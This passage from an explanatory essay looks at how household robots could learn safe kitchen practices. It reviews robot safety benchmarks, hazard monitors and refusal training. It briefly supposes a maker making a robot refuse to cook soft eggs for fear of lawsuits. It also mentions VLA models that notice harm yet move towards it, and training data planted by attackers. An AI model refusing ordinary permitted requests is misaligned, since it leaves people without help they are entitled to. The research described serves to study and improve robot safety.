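In practice the robot will often follow its maker's standard, because the maker chooses the recordings, the scores and the built-in rules before the robot reaches anyone's home. A company can test a rule in a laboratory and apply it consistently, which a family can't. But it may also choose rules that serve its own interests. It could make the robot refuse to cook a soft egg for anyone because it fears a lawsuit, or let the robot skip washing so that it can advertise a ten-minute breakfast.

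The law could set a minimum standard for robot makers, but the breakfast study suggests that a legal requirement can achieve little if it applies at the wrong point. US rules require raw sausage to carry a label with handling instructions, yet participants whose sausage had that label still skipped most of the washes they needed during cooking. A rule requiring makers to build the washing step into their robots would be harder to ignore. It would also be much harder to adjust to a particular household, so it seems better suited to raw meat and melon than to egg yolks.

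A reasonable rule would have the robot follow public guidance by default and depart from it when an informed adult chooses a risk for themselves. For the eggs, it could mention the advice once, remember the answer, and cook the yolks firm for young children and for guests it hasn't asked. People who put more weight on safety will think this too permissive, and others will resent even one warning, but the rule doesn't depend on how many people in the training videos liked runny eggs.

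### Writing the standard as a rule

Once someone has chosen a standard, a designer still has to build it into the robot. The designer could give the robot a strong initial belief that people want clean hands and let it learn the rest from behaviour, but the behaviour can outweigh that belief. In the handwashing calculation, observing two washes in ten occasions shifted the odds by a factor of 35,000 towards a dislike of washing. A robot that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that people like washing would end up with odds of 35 to 1 that they don't.

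A constraint is more robust, because it limits what the robot may do whatever reward it infers. For the melon, the constraint could be:

after touching raw meat, do not touch ready-to-eat food until the gripper is clean

This rule depends on the order of events, since touching sausage and touching melon are each fine on their own. *SafeManip* (2026) shows how to check such rules in recordings of robots at work. It writes them in a version of temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which things must happen, and notes that a robot can complete a task despite contaminating something. It also divides violations by the number of occasions that triggered the rule, much as Cates and colleagues did with handwashing, so that a robot doesn't look safer just because it rarely handles raw meat.

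### Successful runs that break a rule

Most tests of robot policies record only whether the task succeeded. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also checks simulated runs from two existing tests against safety rules. The rules cover eight kinds of problem, such as pressing too hard on furniture, pushing a nearby object aside, or tilting a held object so far that a drink would spill. Each limit must come from a source such as a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, and never from the behaviour of the policies being tested. A majority filter, by contrast, takes its standard of normal behaviour from the same demonstrations it filters.

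In the kitchen test, each policy broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. More capable policies were not clearly safer. Fan and colleagues compared five policies under the same conditions and found success rates from 43% to 82%, but the share of runs without a broken rule was around 50% for each. The most successful policy completed the task but broke at least one rule in 38% of all its runs.

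On one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. When everyone breaks a rule, the practice may be dangerous or the rule may be too strict for the task. Fan and colleagues had already excluded some obvious conflicts, for example by switching off the tilt rule when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack. Their score can't show whether the drawer task can be done without breaking the rule, so they leave that question open. Food-safety officials face a similar problem with the 20-second handwash, which almost nobody performs.

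The rules can also improve a policy. Fan and colleagues took 1,600 runs of one policy and built 607 pairs, each containing a safe success and an unsafe success from the same starting position. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On average over three training runs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The policy couldn't have learned this preference from a score based on success alone, because both runs in every pair succeeded.

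The same approach might work for hygiene if someone built pairs in which one robot washed before cutting the melon and the other didn't, but none of the eight current kinds of rule covers contamination. The limits are also rough, and Fan and colleagues warn that simulated contact forces may be inaccurate.

### Taking the goal but not the movement

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety standard while the robot learns from a person. The robot watches one video of a chore, such as putting something in the fridge, and separates what the person achieved from how they moved.

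1. Software divides the video into segments, and a vision-language model names the change that each one brings about, such as the fridge door being open.
2. For each segment, the robot considers several movements close to the person's own.
3. A set of networks, trained in simulation, predicts whether each movement would lead to a failure such as a collision, too much force or a dropped object.
4. The robot carries out the movements that look safest. If none is safe enough, it reverses its last step and tries another way, if necessary with a different grip.

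Bahety and colleagues tested SafeMimic on seven chores, with five attempts at each. Directly copying the person's movements never completed a chore. SafeMimic completed each chore in at least 40% of attempts, and 0.6% of its actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when the robot explored without the safety check.

This protects the robot and the furniture from bad movements, but it doesn't protect the household from bad practices, because the networks recognise only the failures that the researchers listed in advance. If the person in the video puts a dripping packet of raw chicken on the shelf above the salad, SafeMimic would treat "the chicken is in the fridge" as the goal and put it there. It could also miss good practices. Handwashing changes hardly anything visible in the scene, so software that describes a chore by its visible changes might leave it out.

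### Spotting a hazard on camera

A separate monitor could watch the robot and stop it when something looks dangerous. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 videos of robots causing accidents at home, some made with a physics simulator and the rest with a video generator. They drew some of the hazards from hospital injury records. For each video, annotators marked when the robot first showed visible signs of causing an accident, when the accident became unavoidable, and when the harm occurred. A good monitor has to raise the alarm between the first two moments.

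The tested models, mostly from 2025, had trouble with timing. The model with the best overall score flagged a hazard in 97% of the videos, but in 54% of them it did so too early, before the robot had started to do anything dangerous. Every video contained an accident, so a program that always raised the alarm would have flagged 100%. Newer models may do much better.

Hygiene doesn't fit this design well. The hazards are blows, cuts, burns, shocks, chemicals and damage to property, which all have a moment of impact that a camera can record. Someone who eats contaminated melon may not feel ill until long after the video ends. To catch this, a monitor would have to keep a record that the gripper touched sausage several minutes earlier, but the one Pu and colleagues built for real-time use gives its slower model, which does more reasoning, only the last two frames.

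A robot may also recognise a hazard without acting on it. In *Beyond Behaviour* (October 2026), Vo and Phung showed three VLA models accident videos, including many from *HomeSafe-Bench*. The models' internal activity changed when the harm became visible, though partly just because the picture had changed. The first movements the models produced were mostly towards the danger. Vo and Phung didn't compare these with the models' movements in calm scenes, so the models may only have been carrying on with the task.

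### Refusing a dangerous instruction

The largest improvement comes from teaching robots what not to do. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need almost the same movements, one safe and one dangerous, such as handing a baby a toy and handing it a knife. They based their list of hazards on an international safety standard for robots and a report by Google DeepMind, so the outside standard here comes from industry and a robot developer.

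π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, was trained only on safe tasks. On a real robot arm, it completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching dangerous ones, which used harmless stand-ins such as a soft dummy for the baby. In the baby task, the rates were 89% and 82%. Training had taught the model to hand things over but not when to refrain.

Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of refusals to the training data. In each one, the robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts towards the object and returns to its resting position. The completion rate fell to 0.4% for dangerous tasks and stayed about the same, at 47.4%, for safe ones. In simulation, the refusals were less reliable when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded very similar, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the wording or appearance of the tasks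 it should refuse.

These results concern dangerous instructions, and every demonstration of an ordinary task was safe. In the breakfast example, "Cut up the melon" is a good instruction, but the demonstrators share a dangerous way of carrying it out. Refusing would also be wrong, since the family wants its melon. The robot has to do the task and add a step that most of the demonstrators left out.

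### Does an unsafe habit carry over to a robot?

None of these studies trains a robot on video of people with an everyday unsafe habit and then measures how much of the habit the robot learns. Researchers have given more attention to sabotage. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses dangerous training data mainly as something an attacker plants rather than as ordinary behavior, such as the unwashed hands in the breakfast study.

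The habit might carry over less than the handwashing figures suggest. A model trained on a lot of food-safety advice might wash its gripper even if the people in its videos didn't wash their hands. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. When they had a vision-language model judge instructions directly, it caught 75% of the food hazards. But they suspect that training such models on movements can suppress this knowledge or leave it unused.

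The breakfast study offers most of what an experiment would need. Researchers could train otherwise identical copies of a robot model on videos in which people wash after touching raw meat on 0%, 17%, 50% or 100% of occasions. Each robot could then make sausages and a fruit salad, using the same glowing bacteria, and the researchers could swab the melon. They could also run each set of videos through a majority filter before training, to test whether the filter removes the washing, as expected from the arithmetic. Giving some of the robots the one-sentence rule about raw meat would show how far it corrects the habit of not washing.
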